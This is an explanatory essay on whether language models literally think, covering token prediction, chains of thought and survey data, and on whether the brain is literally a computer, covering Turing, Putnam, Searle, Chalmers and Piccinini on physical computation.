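# Is "thinking" a literal description of what language models do, and is the brain literally a computer?

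## The two claims and what their words mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that engineers adjust during training, rather than from rules written by hand. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies behind them now train most of their models to write out intermediate work before answering, and call this work "thinking" in their products. Some researchers and philosophers take the word literally, and others think it overstates what a text generator does. An older dispute concerns the brain. Neuroscientists and psychologists have described the brain as a computer for some eighty years, and they still disagree about whether the description is literal or a figure of speech.

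Everyone agrees that people think, but not that their brains compute. No one disputes that a language model computes, since all it does is arithmetic on computer chips, but people disagree about whether any of that arithmetic amounts to thinking.

Both claims depend on whether a word applies literally. A word applies literally to a thing that meets its ordinary or technical definition. It is a metaphor when a speaker borrows it from another domain without claiming that the thing meets that definition. A word that applies literally to people can come to apply literally to machines too. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, gives the example of lifting. Only humans and some animals used to lift things, but nobody now thinks it is a figure of speech to say that a forklift lifted something.

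"The brain is a computer" is a claim about what kind of thing the brain is, while "the model is thinking" is about what the model is doing. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) defines a computer as something that can be programmed and treats "the brain computes" as a separate claim, which might be true even if the brain is not a computer.

### How a language model produces text

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. This is the largest whole number that divides both exactly.

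The software first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and produces. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one, and a number such as 1071 may come out as one token or several. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention adds to a token's list some information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One such run, from the text so far to the probabilities, is a forward pass. In symbols, it yields

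$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

which is the probability of each candidate for position *i* given everything before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model would probably rate "be" highest.

To produce a sentence, the software runs the network repeatedly. After each forward pass, it picks a token (the most probable, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities) and adds it to the end of the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive decoding. An answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes, because each pass adds only one token. The software keeps some values from earlier passes, but only to save time, since it could recompute them from the text.

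If the model answers the divisor question at once, the first token of its reply may already have to be "21", and whatever work leads to 21 has to fit into a fixed number of layers. It can instead write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer and that the model reads back as input. In Anthropic's example the chain runs like this:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
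- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each remainder, once written, belongs to the input of every later pass, so the network can pick up 147 from the text and has no need to derive it again. Then comes the answer, token by token in the same way, with the result already on the page. Millière and Buckner report that a chain of thought enables models to solve inherently serial problems, in which each step needs the result of the one before, that no single forward pass can solve. (Anthropic contrasts thinking with answering "in a single pass". That phrase means writing the reply straight off, which still takes one forward pass per token.)

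Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then trained models on many worked examples, and later turned to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward. They rewarded correct answers, and the models came to generate chains of their own. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. It generates the chain and the answer in the same way. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the chain is ordinary generated text between special marker tokens, which software uses to send the chain to a separate stream.

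### Three things that "thinking" may name

In the divisor example, "thinking" could refer to the computation inside a forward pass, the lines of division the model wrote out, or the whole process of getting from the question to the answer.

A model performs the computation inside a forward pass for answer tokens as well as for chain-of-thought tokens, so it happens even when the model writes no intermediate text. Researchers call the lists of numbers inside the network hidden states, and they call it latent reasoning when a model works through a problem in these states. According to Zhu and colleagues, most of a model's processing happens there. They put the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits. The second figure is an upper limit and doesn't show how much of that capacity a model uses for a given problem. Some experimental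 models write no intermediate steps. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies one of them, Huginn-3.5B, which goes through a series of hidden states and generates its answer from the last. The paper calls those states "latent thinking" and written steps "verbal thinking", so "thinking" already has two technical senses.

A model's chain of thought is text. When a person does long division on paper, few people would call the marks the thinking; the marks help the person think and provide a record of it. A chain of thought may relate to the model's computation in the same way, or more loosely, and it takes experiments to find out how far the text reflects what produced the answer.

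The whole process includes every forward pass, the chain, and whatever else happens along the way, which in current systems can be a great deal. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that constructs the prompts, calls external tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. Someone who says that a friend is thinking through her tax return usually means an activity this broad, including looking things up and making corrections. But if thinking is the whole process, the thinker may be the model together with its harness rather than the model alone.

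These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates the path of the hidden states, the visible text, and the amount of step-by-step computation. Asking a model for a chain of thought normally adds text, changes the hidden states, and makes the network run many more times, so a better score afterwards is weak evidence that the text itself caused the improvement. Wang favours hidden states as the default object of study, but only as a working hypothesis, because few existing experiments hold the amount of computation fixed.

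Commercial products use "thinking" to refer to the written chain of thought. Anthropic's interface returns "thinking" blocks ahead of the answer, and the company describes such a block as generated content like the text that follows it. Users see at most a summary of the raw chain, written by a different model. OpenAI tells developers that its models use "reasoning tokens" to "think". It puts "think" in quotation marks there but also uses the word without them on the same page. The tokens stay hidden, but they take up room in the model's input and customers pay for them. One request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google's *Gemini thinking* puts "thinking process" in quotation marks once, then uses "thought" steps, thought summaries and thinking levels as plain product terms.

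The companies do not strictly distinguish the text called "thinking" from the activity. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, describes a thinking block as "a record of the reasoning" that Claude may produce, which can suggest that the reasoning is something other than the block. In the settings, "thinking" more clearly means the text. Where a model lets developers turn thinking off, the chain of thought disappears but the forward passes continue as before. The product label therefore refers to a stretch of text and does not settle whether models think.

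### What "computable" means

The three lines of division above follow a method that goes back to Euclid. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The last number you divided by is the greatest common divisor. The method works because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the remainder, 147, so each step keeps the common divisors while making the numbers smaller. It is an algorithm, a finite set of rules that a person can follow mechanically to a result without knowing why they work. A mathematical function pairs each input with one output, and it is computable if some algorithm gets from every input to its output. The greatest common divisor is a computable function of two numbers.

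In the 1930s, mathematicians needed an exact account of mechanical rule-following to prove that certain problems have no algorithm. Alan Turing gave one in 1936. A Turing machine is a mathematical object with an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies what to write on the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next. Mathematicians can use this definition to prove, for example, that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

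Alonzo Church had arrived at an equivalent definition by a different route, and later attempts at a definition have picked out the same functions. This agreement is the main support for the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person can work out by following rules mechanically. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following rules mechanically" is too informal an idea to use in a proof. The thesis does not imply that everything in nature is a computation or that the brain is a computer, though people sometimes read it that way.

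Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then imitates that machine. A system is Turing complete if it could carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given unlimited memory and time. A laptop qualifies in this idealised sense, and so does a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. Brette accepts that certain educated people are literally computers in a trivial sense, but says that brains, cats and young children are not. The claim that the brain is literally a computer goes much further, because it means that seeing, deciding and moving are also computations, whether or not anybody is deliberately following a rule. A proof of Turing completeness shows what a system could compute with the right set-up and enough memory, but reveals little about what the system actually does, so it does not settle whether brains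 are literally computers or whether language models literally think.

### Thinking and conscious experience

The disputed claim that models think is narrower than the claim that they have an inner life, though many listeners hear the first as implying the second. Masley, who argues that current models really do think and understand, separates the two explicitly using a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, which an outside observer could describe completely. Masley neither assumes nor argues that AI has phenomenal consciousness. Masley argues that thinking mostly does not depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends on aspects of access consciousness that current models can have.

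In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth (2026) asks whether today's AI systems are or could be conscious. Seth grants that they are arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways, but argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. One can accept this and still agree with Masley that the models think.

Thinking and experience may still turn out to be connected. If thinking requires experience, then a model without experience does not think. Masley gives the name "folk-Cartesianism" to the picture of the mind behind that inference, on which many aspects of the mind come as one package that only a conscious observer can hold together. The picture may be right, but it is a substantive view about thinking, and anyone who moves from "not conscious" to "not thinking" has to defend it. Specialists do in fact answer the two questions differently.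 Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, whereas they treat the question of whether models reason as open. (The public is more generous about consciousness: in a survey they cite, 67% of US adults attributed at least some degree of it to ChatGPT.)

### Questions that get run together

Arguments about either claim tend to mix up several questions:

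1. Which definition of "computer" or "thinking" is in use?
2. Does the brain, or the model, meet that definition?
3. Does the description explain anything about what the brain or the model does?
4. Does the process resemble the familiar case, a person thinking or an electronic computer running a program?

People who share a definition can disagree about whether the brain meets it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield held that the brain is literally a computer because he believed that a separate mind programs it. Brette also takes a computer to be something programmable, but he rejects the separate mind and finds nothing else that could literally do the programming. He and Penfield disagree about brains and minds. Brette also disagrees with people who call any machinery a computer if it could in theory compute every computable function, but that disagreement is mainly about the definition. People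 define "reasoning" differently too. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers count a step from premises to a conclusion as reasoning only if the reasoner takes the premises to justify the conclusion. Others require much less, partly so as not to exclude animals. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how a model arrived at 21 and still disagree about whether it reasoned.

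A description can be true without explaining anything. Neuroscientists commonly write that the brain computes the location of a sound. Brette points out that if this means only that people can tell where a sound comes from, "perceive" would do just as well. If it means that the brain locates the sound through a series of small, definite operations, then it is informative and needs evidence. "The model thought about it" can likewise be praise for a good answer or a claim about how the model produced it.

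A word can often apply literally to things that don't much resemble each other. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did calculations. A laptop does them by quite different means, and it still literally computes. Likewise, a model might think in a way that is not very human, and a brain might compute while working nothing like a laptop. Resemblance matters more when people draw conclusions from the word. Masley complains that those who deny that AI can "really think" tend to infer that it can't plan or discover anything new. Whether a model can do those things has to be tested, whichever word turns out to be right.

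## How the words "computer" and "thinking" are used

Some researchers think the argument over whether the brain is a computer is only about a word. Their case, which Brette disputes in *Brains as Computers*, starts from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use. On this view, how people use "computer" settles what it means, and they use it in two ways.

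In computer science, a computer is a machine that could, in theory, compute any computable function. Computer scientists apply the word to DNA computers, quantum computers and analogue computers, none of which works like a laptop, and they seem to mean it literally. Defining a computer as any physical thing that carries out an algorithm would be far too broad. A thrown ball would then count as a computer, because it follows a parabola and a parabola is a computable function, but computer scientists don't use the word that way. Those who call the debate verbal think that a brain could also compute any computable function, so by the first definition the brain is literally a computer.

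Outside computer science, people mostly use "computer" to mean the electronic devices they own. Psychologists and philosophers who know a little more about the hardware tend to mean a human-made machine that takes in inputs, works through a stored program one step at a time, and returns outputs. The brain is clearly not a computer in this sense, or even much like one, because it does a vast number of things at once, has no numbered slots for storing symbols, and constantly acts on the world that supplies its inputs. Researchers should therefore state which definition they are using and stop debating whether the brain is a computer.

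This explains much of the published disagreement. Critics of the comparison often object that a brain controls a body, whose movements change what the senses take in next. That is true, but computer scientists regard control as an ordinary job for a computer, such as an autopilot, so the objection applies only to the everyday definition of "computer".

The verdict is less convincing as an account of the whole dispute. Brette defines a computer as something programmable, which excludes brains, and says that both computer scientists and ordinary speakers use the word this way. If he is right, computer scientists have no agreed definition that the brain meets. The everyday definition also rules out brains too easily. It does so partly by requiring a computer to be human-made, which nobody ever supposed a brain to be. Much of the remaining case depends on features that manufactured machines are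 losing, since the chips that run language models perform thousands of operations at once.

Neither definition covers what a brain does when a person isn't calculating. The claim that matters to most neuroscientists is that processes such as seeing are kinds of computation, and this could be false even if the brain could in theory compute everything computable. So the dispute over whether the brain computes is partly about facts, whereas whether to call it a computer is largely a question of wording.

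"Thinking" also has two uses. AI companies use it as a label for a stretch of text, while in ordinary use it means an activity. Distinguishing the two doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether models think, because everyone on both sides is using the ordinary sense.

### The double metaphor

Brette distinguishes analogies, which state a comparison openly, from metaphors, which leave it unstated. Someone who says the brain is like a computer is drawing an analogy, and a reader can ask in which respects the two are alike. Neuroscientists rarely make that comparison outright, but they routinely use what Brette calls metaphors, such as sensory computation, neural codes, the brain's hardware, and "reading" and "writing" the brain when they mean measuring and stimulating it. Drawing on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, he argues that people who use a metaphor also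 carry over inferences from its original domain, often without noticing. For example, someone who says the brain contains a code may assume that something decodes it.

Brette then argues that the metaphor is a double one. Machines took the name "computer" from people who did calculations, and "memory" was a human ability before it was a machine part. In his view, a computer that opens a text file does not literally remember what anyone wrote. When neuroscientists explain human memory in computer terms, they are borrowing back words that engineers had borrowed from human minds. This would explain why the comparison seems to connect the mental and the physical so neatly. Brette cites Smit and Hacker, critics in Wittgenstein's tradition, who call it "doubly mistaken" to take the brain for a computer. Hacker has long argued that verbs like "remember" and "calculate" apply to whole people and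 animals, and that applying them to a part, such as the brain, makes no sense.

The history is right, but a word taken from human activity can still apply literally to people if it has gained its own definition since. "Force" was once a word for human strength. Physicists borrowed it and defined it exactly, so a physiologist who reports that a muscle exerts a force of 200 newtons is speaking literally and isn't reasoning in a circle. "Computable" gained such a definition in the 1930s, when Turing defined it in terms of symbols and rules, without mentioning understanding. A neuroscientist who uses "compute" in a sense tied to that definition can apply it to the brain with a definite meaning. Brette complains that neuroscientists seldom say whether they mean this, and his argument holds against those who don't.

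### How borrowed words become literal

In "Metaphor and Theory Change" (1979), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a scientific metaphor can be a step toward a literal claim. Some metaphors, such as the atom as a small solar system, are only teaching aids, because physicists can state the theory without them. Others are part of the theory itself, because scientists do not yet have other words for what they are claiming. Boyd's main examples were ideas that psychology borrowed from computing, such as the idea that thought is a kind of information processing. Researchers can use such a metaphor to refer to something they don't yet understand. If brains and computers do have something real in common, further research will identify it and give the metaphor a definite meaning. If they don't, the metaphor should eventually stop producing results. So "it's only a metaphor" is not by itself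 an objection to computational neuroscience, though it counts somewhat against a metaphor if it stays vague for eighty years.

Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that when biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons anticipate, they often mean it literally. Her case rests largely on mathematical models. Psychologists model a person's choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence, which triggers a response once it reaches a threshold. The model predicts both what people choose and how long they take. It also fits fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour. The flies take longer when the strengths are close. Figdor argues that this shared fit gives scientists the same sort of reason to say that flies decide as they have for extending any other scientific term to a new case. Her argument would apply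 to language models if someone had a comparably exact model of human thinking and showed that it fits them too. One model is unlikely to cover thinking, though, because thinking is a much looser notion than choosing between two smells.

Words also become literal more easily, when a field gives them a new technical sense. "Attention", for example, is the name of a mechanism inside language models. In logic, "inference" means drawing a conclusion from premises, but engineers use it to mean running a trained model. A phone that recognises its owner's face is literally performing inference in the engineers' sense, yet nobody concludes that the phone reasons. The word is now literal because it has lost its connection with the old meaning. "Thinking" as a product label is literal in the same way.

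In *Philosophical Investigations*, the source of the idea that meaning is use, Wittgenstein also remarks that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. This seems to rule out machines, but he was describing how people use the word, not making a claim about machines. He added that people say it of dolls too, and perhaps of ghosts. Read as a ban, the remark would only record how people spoke in the 1940s. It is more useful for raising the question of what kind of likeness counts. Language models write very much as people do, but they have no body, childhood or needs. Wittgenstein doesn't say which of these matters, and people who quote him on either side have usually already decided.

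Some AI researchers warn that describing programs in mental terms can lead people to overestimate them. In a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do, which makes it easy to believe that the code does it. He suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review recent versions of this complaint in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Kambhampati and colleagues apply it to chains of thought, which they would rather call "intermediate computations". They think that talk of a model's "reasoning" has led even experts to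 overrate what models can do.

McDermott's advice is good, but it only removes a bad argument. A program that does understand would still understand if it were named G0034. "Intermediate computations" accurately describes what a reasoning model produces, just as "neural activity" accurately describes what goes on in a mathematician, but it doesn't follow from either description that it is false to call these things thinking.

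### Three tests of literal use

Three questions help to tell whether someone who applies a borrowed word is making a literal claim:

- What would make the sentence false?
- Can it be restated in the terms of the domain it is about?
- Which inferences from the ordinary word still hold?

In the forklift example from the previous section, "The forklift lifted the crate" is false if the crate stays on the floor. An engineer can restate it in terms of hydraulic pressure and a rising fork. It also supports the usual inferences that the crate is now higher than it was and that something is bearing its weight. It doesn't follow that the forklift will be tired, but that inference comes from knowing that people get tired, not from the meaning of "lift". Many arguments about thinking machines depend on this distinction between what follows from a word's meaning and what follows from its having been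 used about people.

"The model hallucinated" is harder to take literally. It is false if what the model wrote was accurate, and it can be restated as "the model produced a false statement", but most of what the ordinary word implies doesn't follow. Freire and colleagues cite Mills and Angell, who point out that a hallucination, in the ordinary sense, is a perceptual experience of something that isn't there. A model can give a wrong date without having any perceptual experience. So the word is either a metaphor or a new technical term for an error.

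The sentence "the brain computes the location of a sound" can be false in different ways, depending on what it means. If "computes" is only another word for "perceives", the sentence is false of someone who can't tell where sounds come from. If it refers to a series of elementary operations, the sentence is false when no such operations exist, even if a computable formula describes the process perfectly. Brette gives the example of the planets, which follow laws that anyone can calculate with but don't carry out the steps of a calculation. The sentence may also mean that some state of the brain stands for the location. It must then be possible for that state to be wrong, for instance by standing for "left" when the sound came from the right.

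Restating "the brain computes" without metaphor means saying which events in which cells are the steps, and which states hold the intermediate results. A neuroscientist who can do this for a particular circuit is no longer relying on the metaphor. As for inferences, if something computes a result, one can ask where in the process an error occurred, and whether another device could get the same result by the same method. Both questions make sense for a brain circuit once its steps are known. "Computes" doesn't imply that a programmer wrote the instructions, although "computer" implies something close to that on Brette's definition. The tests therefore give no single answer for the whole brain, since "the brain computes" could be literally true of locating sounds and a figure of speech for falling in love.

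"The model is thinking" has a clear literal meaning when it refers to the text that comes before an answer. In that sense, the sentence is false when the developer has switched thinking off, and engineers can restate it in terms of tokens. Its meaning is less clear when it refers to an activity. Suppose a model has just written out several lines of division and found that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. One might agree that it wasn't thinking if it had stored the answer to that question, or if the lines of division had no effect on what it wrote next. Someone who would always say "it's thinking", or always say that it isn't, whatever experiments showed, isn't using the word to describe the process.

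Publishers' policies contain an example of the second kind. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, quotes guidance from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that language models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and asks which tasks the policy refers to and how reliably a given system does them. Until the policies specify some tasks, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. Lin lists "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs have no understanding at all" as opposite forms of one misconception.

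Nobody can yet write down everything that happens in a brain, but engineers can write down every multiplication in a language model. This doesn't help much with restatement, because a list of billions of multiplications doesn't show which patterns among them would amount to considering a problem. Freire and colleagues report a suggestion by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The replacement is safer, but it is a weaker claim rather than a restatement, since it would be equally true of a printed answer sheet.

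The remaining question is which inferences the word "thinking" supports, and researchers can investigate these separately. If a friend is thinking about a division problem, people expect her to take longer over a harder one, notice when a remainder looks wrong, be able to give her reasons, and use the result later if it becomes relevant. Some of this clearly holds for reasoning models, since they write more tokens for some problems than for others. Experiments are needed to find out whether the reasons they give are the ones that produced the answer. People also expect a thinking friend to be conscious. They agree that a forklift can lift without getting tired, though a person can't, but they disagree about whether something can think without being conscious.

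### Turing's prediction and what people say now

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to be worth discussing and replaced it with a practical test. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. The prediction covers both how people talk and whether others contradict them, and the two have not changed together.

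Many users see something like thought in language models. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American adults who had used one. The survey asked whether the model they used most "acts like it" shows "the capacity to think and reason". 14% chose "much of the time", 25% "some of the time" and 31% "at least a small amount of the time", while 18% said "not at all" and 13% didn't know. The total is 69% if the small amounts count and 39% if they don't, and Rainie (2025), who directs the centre, gives the lower figure in the summary. Among people who regularly talked with a model by voice, 79% saw at least a little thinking and reasoning, compared with 51% of those who never did. The survey can't show whether a voice makes a model seem more like a thinker or whether people who already see it as one are readier to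 talk to it.

Researchers seemed more sceptical at about the same time. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields. When asked, "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?", 29% agreed. Reasoning, described in the survey as logical inference, was one of the most commonly chosen criteria of intelligence. It was chosen by 83% of respondents, and 59% said that current systems lacked it. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to call existing ones intelligent. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, so they may not represent their fields, and reasoning models were only a few months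 old at the time.

The 69% of American users and the 29% of researchers can't be compared directly because the two groups answered different questions. The users described how a model acts, and a small amount of thinking counted as a yes. The researchers had to say whether systems are intelligent, which is a different word and a stronger claim. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Among those who used language models at least weekly, 44.9% said that the interactions felt slightly human-like, 36.2% moderately, 5.3% completely and 12.1% not at all. This question was about resemblance, so someone could answer "not at all" and still believe that the model thinks.

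Studies of written language also count different things, which can make their findings seem to conflict. Aune, Baker, Mackiewicz and Smith (2025) searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for mental verbs used with "AI" and "ChatGPT". Digital Journal reports that such pairings were infrequent. The most common verb with "AI" was "needs", at 661 occurrences, which can also describe things without minds, as in "the car needs petrol". According to News from the States, the researchers found that verbs such as "learns" did not always treat the technology like a person when read in context. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found anthropomorphic language in 74% of one year's abstracts from ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and in 88% of news articles from the same period. These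 findings can both be right, because a text can contain one such phrase among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Counts like these also depend on which phrases researchers choose to count. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists "The model thinks" as language that attributes a cognitive capability to an AI system, with separate categories for feeling and wanting. This classification is reasonable, but it applies whether or not the sentence is true, so a rising count can't show that writers are making more mistakes.

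People did come to speak of machines thinking, as Turing predicted, though about two decades later than he expected. He was also wrong that they could do so without expecting an objection. Freire and colleagues' review is largely a collection of such objections.

Even if the objections stopped, this would not show that models think. Near the start of the same paper, Turing remarks that if common usage determined the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could answer his question, which he considered absurd. Usage does determine what a word means, so if everyone used "thinking" for any long calculation, a model doing a long calculation would literally be thinking in that sense. But once the meaning is settled, usage doesn't determine whether the sentence is true. English speakers called whales fish for centuries, and most of them took the name to imply something false about what whales were like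 inside. Companies can also change usage by printing a word on a button. If people one day stop objecting to "the model is thinking", they may have learned something about models, or the word may have come to mean less than it did. A survey that only records what they say would give the same result either way.

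## What it takes for a physical system to compute

Turing's definition of a computable function is about mathematical objects. To find out whether a brain or a chip computes, one also needs to know what it takes for a physical thing to carry out an abstract computation, a relation philosophers call implementation. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares this problem to asking whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. Number theory can settle the question once someone has counted the clouds, but it doesn't help them decide where one cloud ends and the next begins. Similarly, people can use the theory of computation to learn a lot about what a physical system can do, but only after they have established that it is a computer.

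### The rock that adds 5 and 7

The simplest answer, now called the simple mapping account, goes back to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. On this account, a system performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the steps of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the condition more exactly. Let $f$ be the matching. If the computation goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, then whenever the system is in a physical state $p_1$ with $f(p_1) = s_1$, it next enters a state $p_2$ with $f(p_2) = s_2$. A pocket calculator meets this condition when someone enters 5 and 7 and the display shows 12.

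Unfortunately, a rock also meets this condition. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond takes a rock over three seconds and matches its states in the first, second and third seconds to 5, 7 and 12. Under this matching, the rock has added 5 and 7. If its next sum also contains a 5, the matching can pair 5 with "the state at second 1 or second 4". Matching the third state to 35 instead of 12 would make the same rock multiply 5 and 7.

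In 1988, Putnam turned this kind of trick into a proof, which Chalmers (1996) goes through step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so its complete physical state never repeats, and each interval has its own set of physical states. We can then define A as "in a state from interval 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "in a state from interval 2, 4 or 6". The rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton should. A different grouping would match the rock to any other automaton of this type, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system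 implements all of them.

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

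If this is right, "the brain computes" is true but uninformative about brains. Richmond points out that vision scientists have disagreed about whether the visual system adds the responses of the eye's different colour receptors or subtracts one from another. If the brain trivially did both, they would have nothing to disagree about. Richmond also argues that if a rock runs the same addition algorithm as a brain, the algorithm can't explain why people, unlike rocks, can do arithmetic. Nor could anyone explain why one computer is more powerful than another if every object ran every program.

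Putnam and Searle concluded that the computational theory of mind was flawed. Most of the philosophers who replied thought the simple mapping account was at fault instead, and tried to say which matchings count as computation.

### What would have happened with other inputs

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the sequence of states an automaton goes through in one run. An automaton also has rules for states and inputs that never come up in that run, and a system implements the automaton only if it would have followed those rules too. If someone had entered 5 and 8, the calculator would have shown 13, but no one could have made the rock add them.

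The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If these four temperatures stand for 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to act as a NOT gate, a component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in. But a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool down, so the rock doesn't reliably follow the rule "0 becomes 1".

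Chalmers then shows that his own first repair is too weak. A rock would still implement every automaton that takes no input if it contained a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever position someone leaves it. The clock makes the sequence of states reliable, and the dial's other positions provide further sequences to match with the automaton's states that this run missed. Automata with inputs are harder to implement this way, but a system that also records its inputs can do it. For example, if such a system always outputs zero, it would count as running a program that checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever it finds.

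Chalmers solves this by using automata whose overall state has many parts. Each part has a rule for how it changes depending on the other parts, and each must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. To fake one of these automata, every region would have to keep a record of all the regions at every step. A system with only three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size. Chalmers admits that such a system is conceivable and that his definition wrongly counts it as computing, but no rock or wall is anything like it. Searle's wall doesn't run Wordstar, because its molecules would not have moved as the program requires if someone had pressed a different key.

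Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers that over a limited time every open system still implements the trace of a program's run. That is true, and Chalmers doesn't deny it. They disagree about whether it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. It plainly matters for computing, because a film of a calculator showing 12 isn't adding anything. It is less obvious that it matters for conscious experience. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked how disconnecting an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences. This is a difficulty for people who think that computation produces experience, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that brains compute.

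Even on Chalmers's account, everything computes something, because every object implements an automaton with a single state. He accepts this because very few objects implement any particular complicated automaton. But on his account, saying that the brain computes is uninformative unless we specify which computation it carries out.

### Functions and meanings

Searle expected people to tighten the definition and thought it wouldn't help. He grants that researchers might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a program, but he thinks nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. He compares the pattern to a chair-shaped object found in nature, which would function as a chair only if someone used it as one. Unlike a commercial computer, which has a user, a brain has nobody inside it to read the symbols.

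Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, gives an account of how something can be a computer without a user. He defines a computing mechanism as a system of parts whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings of digits according to a general rule. He uses "function" as biologists and engineers do. The heart makes noise, for example, but its function is to pump blood. A digit is a state that affects the other parts according to which of a few types it belongs to. In a chip, a memory cell settles at one of two voltages, and small variations in either voltage don't change how the components it feeds respond. Hurricanes and planetary systems have no functions, so they don't compute. A stomach has a function but doesn't process digits, so it doesn't compute either. Within a laptop, the fan and the battery take no part in the computing.

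Functions also explain how a system can miscompute. If a broken calculator shows 13 for 5 + 7, a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other mathematical function. On Piccinini's account it has miscomputed, which is what its owner would say. He also points out that engineers and neuroscientists look for evidence about which computation a system performs, and they would have no reason to if the answer were up to them. He therefore takes Putnam's result as a reason to reject Putnam's assumptions. The account's weak point is its reliance on biological function, which is controversial, and Piccinini doesn't commit to a theory of it. But Searle can't easily raise this objection, because in the same lecture he treats it as a plain fact that hearts pump blood.

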